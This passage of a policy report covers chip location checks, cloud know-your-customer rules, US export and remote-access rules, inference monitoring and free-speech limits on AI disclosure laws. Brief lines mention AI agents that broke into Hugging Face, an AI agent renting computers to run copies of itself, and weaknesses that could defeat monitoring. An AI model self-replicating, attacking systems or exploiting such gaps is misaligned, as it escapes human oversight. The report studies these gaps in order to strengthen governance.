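3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Only the chip with that key could have produced it, and it could not have prepared the response in advance.
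5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signal has to travel both ways, so the conversion is

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, this rules out China, whose nearest large territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 1,900 kilometres away. Radio signals through air travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious inspector who assumed that speed would get a limit of 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out China.

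The true distance is usually shorter because cables seldom run straight and the chip takes time to sign. If signing takes 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 800 kilometres each way, but unless the signing time is known, the limit has to stay at 1,000 kilometres.

With several servers, the possible area shrinks to where their circles overlap. Suppose a chip registered in Malaysia responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds and to one in Bangkok in 6. It must then be within 1,000 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur and 600 kilometres of Bangkok. That area covers southern Thailand and its surroundings but no part of Malaysia, so somebody has moved the chip.

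A slow response shows very little about where a chip is. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, including much of southern China, and a congested network could cause the same delay for a chip a few streets away. Location is also harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a response in well under 2 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam.

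Supporters of the method stress that an attacker can add delay but not remove it. A commentary in the Washington Examiner argues that tampering would therefore only enlarge the area where the chip could be and arouse suspicion. This is true if the chip's key is secret, the servers are honest and the inspector assumes a high enough signal speed. Avellar and Grunewald, however, warn that an adversary with unusually fast connections, or control of a landmark server, could make a chip seem to be somewhere it is not.

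The check also does not cover chips that are switched off in a warehouse or on a ship. Smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them, so a rule needs a register of chips and a date by which each one must respond. A chip that missed the date would be worth investigating even if nobody knew where it was.

### Inspections and company statements

Officials can also send someone to check where the chips are, or ask the company. The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of the methods they think the United States could introduce within about a year.

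| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Papers can be false |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Takes many trained staff |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up | Video can be faked |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Video can be faked |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register and secure places to receive chips |
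| Timed responses | High | Not invasive | Misses chips before installation |

The high rating for inspections needs a caveat after the server case. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived the manufacturer's own auditors in August 2025 and, according to The Indian Express, tried to mislead a Commerce Department officer that December. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that machines run, rather than rely on their labels. A powered-on chip can also prove its identity with its secret key, so this electronic check strengthens the physical inspection.

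A company attestation is a signed statement about where the company's chips are. It costs little, and an honest company will usually get it right, but it is weakest against the people the rule is meant to catch. The server case again involved false documents, according to the indictment. A false statement may at least give prosecutors grounds for a charge.

Under the random-return method, the owner would have a day or two to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Operators already remove chips for repair. One study of 1,056 A100 and H100 processors found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. If a tenth of a customer's chips are missing, 30 requests have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent are missing, it takes about 300 requests to get a similar chance, so the method is better at detecting large diversions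 than small ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, doesn't have enough staff to inspect every site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking with timed responses first and saving visits for risky exports and suspicious results. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top figure is 0.5% of the value of the servers in the March case, though it excludes the cost of investigating alarms.

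International nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because they concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. Location checks have the same limitation if they cover only registered chips from cooperative manufacturers. For example, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Tracking Nvidia's exports would not have revealed those chips.

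### What exists and what is only proposed

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring large groups of processors, in December 2025. It became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and can verify their identity and location. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the tracked processors are probably around 1 percent of the total. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to follow its own AI chips between its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet controls those buildings, which makes tracking much easier.

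Researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary version of the timed check on Nvidia H100 chips, showing that a chip can respond and a server can time the response. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, using servers it runs itself, and that the feature will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. No published field trial appears to have tested the method against people trying to hide chips, or measured how often it raises false alarms across thousands of sites.

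*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of ping-based tracking as high but estimated that a secure system would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald estimated one. One difficulty is that an owner who can reinstall an old version of the chip's built-in software may be able to remove the location check. According to the paper, the H100's protection against this is probably not secure enough. A tracking rule that has to withstand a determined owner might therefore require new chips.

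Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different approach, in which systems confirm that they are still close to one another without revealing where the group is. This is less intrusive. It would detect a machine being moved away from the group, but not the diversion of an entire data centre's equipment.

More ambitious proposals would control what a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses a chip that determines its own location and limits its operation in a restricted country. Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside the AI chip to enforce rules that the parties had agreed on. If this processor resisted all tampering, inspectors would not need to know where the chip was, because the rules would hold anywhere. But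 that level of resistance is very hard to achieve when the owner has physical access to the hardware and may have a government's resources.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On May 15, eight House members from both parties introduced a version that would make companies such as Nvidia add location technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS notes that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification.

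The industry's lobbying groups opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on March 3, rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It warned that rushed, costly features could damage global trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have technical experts evaluate the methods before it required any.

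The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless approved the bill unanimously later that month, soon after the server indictment. House Rules Committee (2026) papers show that in June its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, drafted an amendment closer to the industry's request. It would have required the Commerce Department to first assess which mechanisms were feasible and what they would cost. Unlike the lobbying groups, six companies supported the bill that month, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expected verification to bring faster export approvals and larger sales.

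Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, then gave an account of Nvidia's private position that differed sharply from the association's. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Foster has an interest in the bill's passage, so his account is weak evidence on its own.

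On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that Commerce Department officials could audit their chips. It would also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time. Huang had resigned on November 12 after reports about a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and returned eleven days later to face questions in Congress.

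The association's strongest objection no longer holds for software that cooperative customers install, because a company can hardly require its customers to use something infeasible. The objection still has some force for a tamper-resistant check on the chip itself, but the bill did not require such a check. Newsroom America reports that facility inspections or company attestations would also have satisfied the draft.

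Nvidia's own policy has obvious gaps. It applies only to certain cloud providers, and Nvidia earns money from the chips while running the system that would reveal their diversion. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedure. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026), the new security and compliance chiefs will report to Huang, and CBS News reports that the compliance chief will also answer to the board. A legal duty would let the government set the terms and punish failures.

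The objection about trust is harder to dismiss. Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a mandate would make American technology look like an instrument of US government control, even though companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that lobbies for the bill, replies that the text forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions. It does not ban building them. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to suspect that tracking is a first step towards remote control.

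By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The House had passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose approval was needed, agreed to include the act in the final package, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland.

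The act had not become law by December 5, 2026. Negotiators had not yet released the final defence bill, and Congress still had to pass it. Defence bills have passed every year for half a century, so the odds are good, but a year earlier Nvidia and the White House had helped get another chip measure removed at this stage. According to Eastland, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. How much the law achieves would depend on the department, which could require timed responses from every chip or accept inventories that companies compile themselves.

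The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing export rules and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.

### What a chip's location says about AI risk

Tracking advanced chips shows roughly where they are and, if the register is accurate, who is supposed to hold them. This matters for AI risk because it indicates who could train or run a very large model. If 50,000 advanced chips disappear from a company's data centres, officials have reason to look for an undeclared cluster.

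A location check reveals very little about how chips are used. A processor responds to a landmark server the same way whether it is forecasting the weather, training a frontier model or running agents that attack another company's computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American developer, and there is no suggestion that their chips were in a prohibited location. A location check also would not show that a customer in China was renting a chip that had never left Malaysia.

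Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat the location, the user and the use as three separate things to verify. They suggest two ways to check use. The first is to compare a customer's declared purpose with its normal business, which they rate as having low effectiveness. The second is to audit how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to each customer, which they rate as having medium effectiveness. These audits depend on records that the cloud providers hold.

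## 2023 to 2026: Cloud providers and rented computing power

A company that owns no advanced chips can still train a large model by renting them. A location check cannot show who is renting a chip, but the cloud provider knows who the customer is, how many chips they use and for how long. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that governments make providers check their largest customers. American officials and legislators have tried several times to write such a duty into law. The main duty now in force dates from November 2026 and is aimed at China.

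### What a provider already knows

Few developers can afford to build and run a data centre for frontier AI, so most rent. The cloud market is concentrated, which lets a regulator reach many developers through a handful of firms. Those firms also have useful records, because they charge by the chip and the hour, and a customer who orders a large cluster has to specify the type of chip and how the chips should be connected.

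The bill is enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 30 days, the limit is

10,000 chips × 2.6 million seconds × 10^15 = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

In real training, chips run below full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the total would be about 10^25 operations, which is the EU threshold. The provider would then need to know how busy the chips were, which it can usually measure without opening the customer's files.

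Renting out computing power also gives a government control that it loses when a chip is sold. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) note that nobody can recall an exported chip, and that many small shipments can add up to a large cluster. A cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They thought a ban would push Chinese companies towards suppliers that the United States could not monitor.

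### A know-your-customer scheme for computing

Egan and Heim proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer checks for cloud providers. Banks must establish who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious activity. When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud providers had no such obligation, even towards customers renting the most advanced chips.

The scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, initially set at about the level used to train GPT-4, so it would have affected a handful of projects in 2023. Providers would keep a running total for each customer and start the checks before the customer reached the threshold. A provider would then have to:

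1. Identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls it or owns at least 25 percent, and compare the answers with government registries.
2. Ask in general terms what the computing is for, and who else will use it if the customer plans to sublet.
3. Watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but whose usage looks like training.
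4. Report customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government.
5. Keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

A high-risk profile might include a place on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. Such a request matters most for frontier safety because it could alert officials to an unusually large training run by a reputable company. Egan and Heim add that checking that a customer is a real legal entity would make it harder for an AI agent to rent computers to run copies of itself.

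The banks' experience suggests two ways the scheme could fail. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them, and began to comply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then started splitting their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or providers. A provider can look for related accounts among its own customers, but detecting a project split across providers would require them to compare customers. Antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on what providers may share.

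### From checking customers to enforcing rules

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud providers, who would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell the government and, in some cases, enforce the rules. The paper compares providers with airlines, which maintain security plans, record passengers, check identities and refuse boarding.

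Suppose a developer rents a cluster and reports a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold, but the provider's records show that the rented chips could have performed 3 × 10^26. The developer may have used the rest for experiments or for serving users, but the gap gives a regulator a reason to ask how it was used. If the developer has filed nothing, the provider's records may be the only sign that the run took place.

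Heim and colleagues would let cloud providers keep most records themselves and give them to the government only when the law requires it, for example in response to a warrant. Regulators could require automatic reports in a few cases, such as very large training runs. This would limit what the state collects about ordinary customers while preserving records for investigators to examine after an incident.

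Enforcement is the most troublesome of the four roles. A provider could refuse to run a model that lacks a required licence, or disable a system that is spreading like a computer worm. But some providers have a commercial interest in the developers they would police. Microsoft partners with OpenAI, while Amazon and Google partner with Anthropic and also build their own models. A provider might be too lenient with its partner or too quick to suspend a rival. Except in an emergency, it would be safer for a regulator to decide and for the provider to carry out the decision.

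### What the machines reveal about a workload

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a customer is running from outside signs, such as the cluster's size, its network connections and how heavily its chips are used. Pretraining typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks while they constantly exchange data. A chatbot's traffic rises and falls with user demand, and separate groups of chips can handle separate requests.

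Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use such signs to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. The signs do not reveal what data a model is learning from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To verify either today, a provider would have to inspect the customer's code and data. They hope that "confidential computing", which keeps data private even while a chip is processing it, could eventually let a customer prove a specific fact without revealing anything else. For now, the technology often hinders oversight because providers sell it as a guarantee that they cannot see what customers are running.

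Reasoning models have made it harder to distinguish training from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a huge number of answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of that work is inference, although its purpose is training. The same is true when an older model generates synthetic data for a new one. A provider that classified every job as either training or inference could misclassify a large part of a modern training effort.

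Nobody seems to have published an error rate for classifying frontier-scale jobs that customers try to disguise, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. The error rate matters because covered training runs are rare. If a provider hosts 10,000 large jobs and ten are frontier training runs, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will raise about 100 false alarms. Classification could therefore help a provider decide which customers to question, but it would be weak evidence for cutting anyone off.

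### Two American attempts that failed

President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to check their customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the checks to domestic customers, because an American company could just as easily produce a dangerous model.

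Caputo notes that the order's revocation in January 2025 did not automatically cancel the rules made under it, but this rule was still only a proposal. It rested partly on an older order from the last days of Trump's first term, so the revocation left part of its legal basis in place. The department does not appear to have issued a final version, and providers never had to comply.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered American customers too. Before selling a customer enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of a large cluster would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it planned to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for the attorney general and be able to shut down the customer's resources. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and Senate Bill 53 contains no similar duties.

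### Renting chips that China cannot buy

Washington returned to the subject because of China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department required a licence to send advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether this covered chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia while a Chinese company rented them. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to serve Chinese customers. According to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

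The department had long told cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It first tried to limit Chinese access without changing that position. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for selling H200 chips to China, but only with customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. On May 31 it issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed a licence (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). None of these measures clearly stopped a Chinese company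 from renting chips owned by someone else.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by adding remote access to the activities that export law covers, so the Commerce Department could require licences for it and impose penalties. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate has its own version with sponsors from both parties, but the bill was still pending in early December, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

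### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department released an interim final rule, a type of rule that can take effect before the public comments. It came into force three days later. The department's announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

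The rule restricts both where chips go and who uses them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on each product, its quantity and its destination, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore continue to equip their data centres in these countries more easily than local competitors.

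The second part applies to data centres in every foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, a figure The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

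That is a very low limit for frontier training. Running at full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. Biden's order set its reporting threshold for clusters more than 130 times higher. The new limit makes sense as a way to deny Chinese companies computing power for any use, including inference, but it would be far too low for a rule meant to cover only frontier developers.

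The rule adds up capacity across data centres that work as one, so splitting the chips among several buildings does not avoid it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier must also obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. "Knowing your customer becomes a condition of access to the hardware," said Liu Han-Wei, a law professor in Singapore, in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*.

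This is close to the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, and uses the supply of chips to enforce it abroad. However, suppliers and data centres keep most of the information, which is much more about who the customer is than what the customer is doing. Under one exemption that does depend on use, a data centre may serve Chinese companies without a licence if the chips only run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, and the supplier reports the arrangement. A provider that sees only chip-hours and network traffic would struggle to confirm that the customer never used the chips to train a chatbot.

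The legal position is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed new authority. The department also says that its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, such as buying chips for a data centre where a Chinese company will use more than half the capacity, and it urges violators to report themselves. Yet CNA describes such rentals as legal until November. The government's argument is stronger where a supplier bought chips on behalf of a Chinese customer, since the chips were physically exported, than where a data centre found a new tenant for chips it already owned.

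The controls also leave a large geographical gap because they concern chips sent abroad. Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered those customers. A Chinese company may now face more scrutiny when it rents chips in Johor than in Virginia.

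| Measure | What it asks of providers | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Identify foreign customers; report their large training runs | Apparently never made final |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | Identify buyers of very large amounts of computing; be able to shut them down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nothing directly; lets the Commerce Department license remote access | Passed by the House; pending in the Senate |
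| Commerce Department rule, November 2026 | Foreign data centres must check who owns their customers and may need a licence to serve Chinese companies | In force; comments open until January 19, 2027 |
| Remote-access provisions of the AI Overwatch Act | Restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet law |

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Nvidia warned in July that such a rule could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard.

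No federal law appears to require an American cloud provider to tell the government that an American customer is training a frontier model. Customer checks began as a proposal for overseeing frontier AI generally, but the United States has adopted them mainly as a trade control.

### A trigger for heavy inference

Caputo suggested that governments monitor inference compute as well as training. A rule based on this could require providers to report any model whose inference compute exceeds its training compute. This sounds reasonable, since it seems to identify models with unusually heavy workloads.

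Take the model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens from the earlier example, which needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this one uses

2 × (4 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token

It reaches the trigger after

(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (8 × 10^11) = 4.5 × 10^13 tokens

or 45 trillion. A service with 100 million daily users who each account for 10,000 tokens, including the documents they upload and the model's hidden reasoning, handles a trillion tokens a day. It would have to file a report after 45 days, even if people used it only for homework and office emails.

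Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and inference takes two, so a model of any size reaches the trigger once it has processed three times as many tokens in inference as it was trained on. Qwen3-8B, the small model trained on 36 trillion tokens, would reach it after 108 trillion. GPT-3, trained on 300 billion, would reach it after 900 billion, which the service above would process in less than a day. The rule would be easiest to trigger for an old model trained on little text, and would mostly measure how popular a model is.

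The reporting threshold would also miss dangerous uses. If each of the 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack had processed 10 million tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model, together they would have used 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/6,400 of the amount that triggers a report. The real figures are not public, but the agents would have had to use thousands of times more than this to trigger one.

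Providers would also find the rule hard to apply. They often don't know which model a customer is running or how much compute went into training it. When several providers serve the same model, each sees only part of the total.

A limit on each customer would be more useful than a limit on each model. A provider could look for a customer whose inference use suddenly grows far beyond what its stated purpose would need. Egan and Heim suggested this kind of check for computing in general, although they left inference outside the main scope of their scheme. But a cloud provider usually sees only the developer that rents the chips. The developer sees the people and companies sending requests, so it would have to do most of the checking.

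*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why monitoring inference is harder than checking who rents a cluster for training. A training customer is typically a large company that commits to a long job. Inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by software, and one user can spread them across many accounts.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 already have a commercial product or service to build on. This is weaker evidence of readiness than it seems, because the rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that the technology would withstand someone determined to defeat it. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

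### Computing that no outside provider sees

An AI developer that owns its data centres has no outside cloud provider to check on it. Heim and colleagues would treat such a developer as its own provider, so that Google or Meta could not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. This closes the legal gap but loses the main advantage of oversight through cloud providers, which is that someone other than the developer keeps the records. A regulator would therefore need the power to inspect the developer's logs or compare them with independent evidence such as chip purchases and electricity use.

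A country can regulate foreign cloud providers only while they need something from it. The November rule works because data centres everywhere want Nvidia's chips, but it has much less effect on a Chinese cloud provider that uses Huawei's. Heim and colleagues argue that if only one country imposes checks, customers may move to places with weaker ones, and that other governments will want assurances about privacy before they cooperate. Some governments are starting to collect information for their own purposes. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard.

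Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers may become able to spread large training runs across many smaller sites, and recommends that governments require owners to register clusters based on their memory as well as computing power.

Open-weight models create a more lasting gap. At one byte per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 400 gigabytes of memory, and a single server with eight H100s has 640. A company, a university or a criminal group could own such a server. No cloud provider would see how it was used, and it would fall far below any threshold designed for large clusters. Ansari notes that a platform can still close the account of a user who strips out a model's safeguards, but that control doesn't reach someone running the model on private hardware.

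The monitoring tools also depend on an honest operator. A company that serves a model could misstate which model is answering or tamper with the system meant to prove it. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate when the operator is a state with advanced technical abilities.

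## Speech, privacy and trade secrets: the rights disputes up to 2026

Frontier AI oversight requires companies to publish documents, report incidents and open their records, and each of these duties can conflict with a legal right. In the United States, the strongest objection is based on free speech and applies most to the risk assessments that state laws require companies to publish. Privacy matters most for checks on cloud customers, while trade-secret law matters most for disclosures about training methods and data. Chip controls raise fewer rights questions, unless officials use them to punish a developer.

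### How US courts test compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, so US courts treat a duty to publish information as a regulation of speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can.
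- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", as long as they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The lenient test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer, whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let the state require a warning that those clients might still owe court costs. For many years, courts usually applied this test to rules requiring businesses to disclose facts.

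*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the test harder to rely on. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and partly because abortion was controversial. Companies now argue that even a true statement fails the test if people dispute the subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has ruled both ways on scientific disputes. In 2019 it let the city of Berkeley make shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in pockets. It later blocked cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger.

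In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing moderation policies, but these reports would also have required companies to explain their views on politically charged categories chosen by the state. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also decided in 2024, the court blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children. It treated the assessments as compelled speech even though they would have gone to the state in confidence.

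### The climate ruling of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. The decision is the best guide so far to how the court might treat SB 53.

One law requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, and later from their suppliers and customers. The other requires companies to report publicly on the financial risks they face from climate change. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a divided panel treated a company's figures on its own emissions as factual commercial speech useful to investors. The duty to report those figures probably survives intermediate scrutiny. The judges credited studies in which mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

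The court applied strict scrutiny to the other duties, which probably fail it. Emissions by suppliers and customers were too remote from the reporting company's own business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required predictions about future legislation, lawsuits and damage to reputation. They also required opinions on how climate change should shape the company's strategy, all on a politically contested subject and within a framework set by the state.

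The ruling concerns only who is likely to win, and WilmerHale expects further appeals. The court said that California could have tried to lower emissions by less restrictive means, such as regulating them directly. For AI, the same reasoning would favour mandatory safety standards over published risk reports. Judges who block disclosure duties could therefore push legislators towards standards that most developers would find far more burdensome.

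### Incident reports, risk assessments and frameworks

The duties in SB 53 differ a good deal in how well they would stand up to a challenge.

| Duty | Closest comparison | Likely strength in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Report the facts of an incident | A company's figures on its own emissions | Strong |
| Publish an assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports | Doubtful |
| Write and publish a safety framework | Reports on content moderation in *X Corp.* | Uncertain |
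| Follow the framework once published | Laws against misleading customers | Strong |

An incident report mostly consists of facts about a company's own operations, such as when someone stole a model's weights or who was hurt. Because the report is confidential, the state can't argue that it helps customers compare products. But companies have long had to report accidents and drug side effects to regulators, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices. SB 53's deception category is the most open to challenge because it requires a judgment about risk. LawAI's proposal to list observable events instead would make the duty easier to defend and to apply.

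A published risk assessment is much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. It predicts rare events on which experts disagree, and the law defines which catastrophes count. California could reply that the assessment is about the developer's own product, that the developer chooses the method and the conclusion, and that leading companies already publish similar documents. A judge might accept this, since a warning about a dangerous model is closer to an ordinary product safety warning than to a forecast of climate policy. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid forcing companies to adopt the government's framing. A law could require developers to publish which tests they ran and how the model scored. Such a law would be easier to defend in court, but the public would not learn how dangerous the developer thinks the model is.

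The duty to follow a published framework mainly regulates conduct. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial statements, and the Federal Trade Commission has for years taken action against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The duty to write the framework is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because the state chooses its ten topics. If a court struck down that duty, a developer could avoid the duty to follow a framework by not publishing one.

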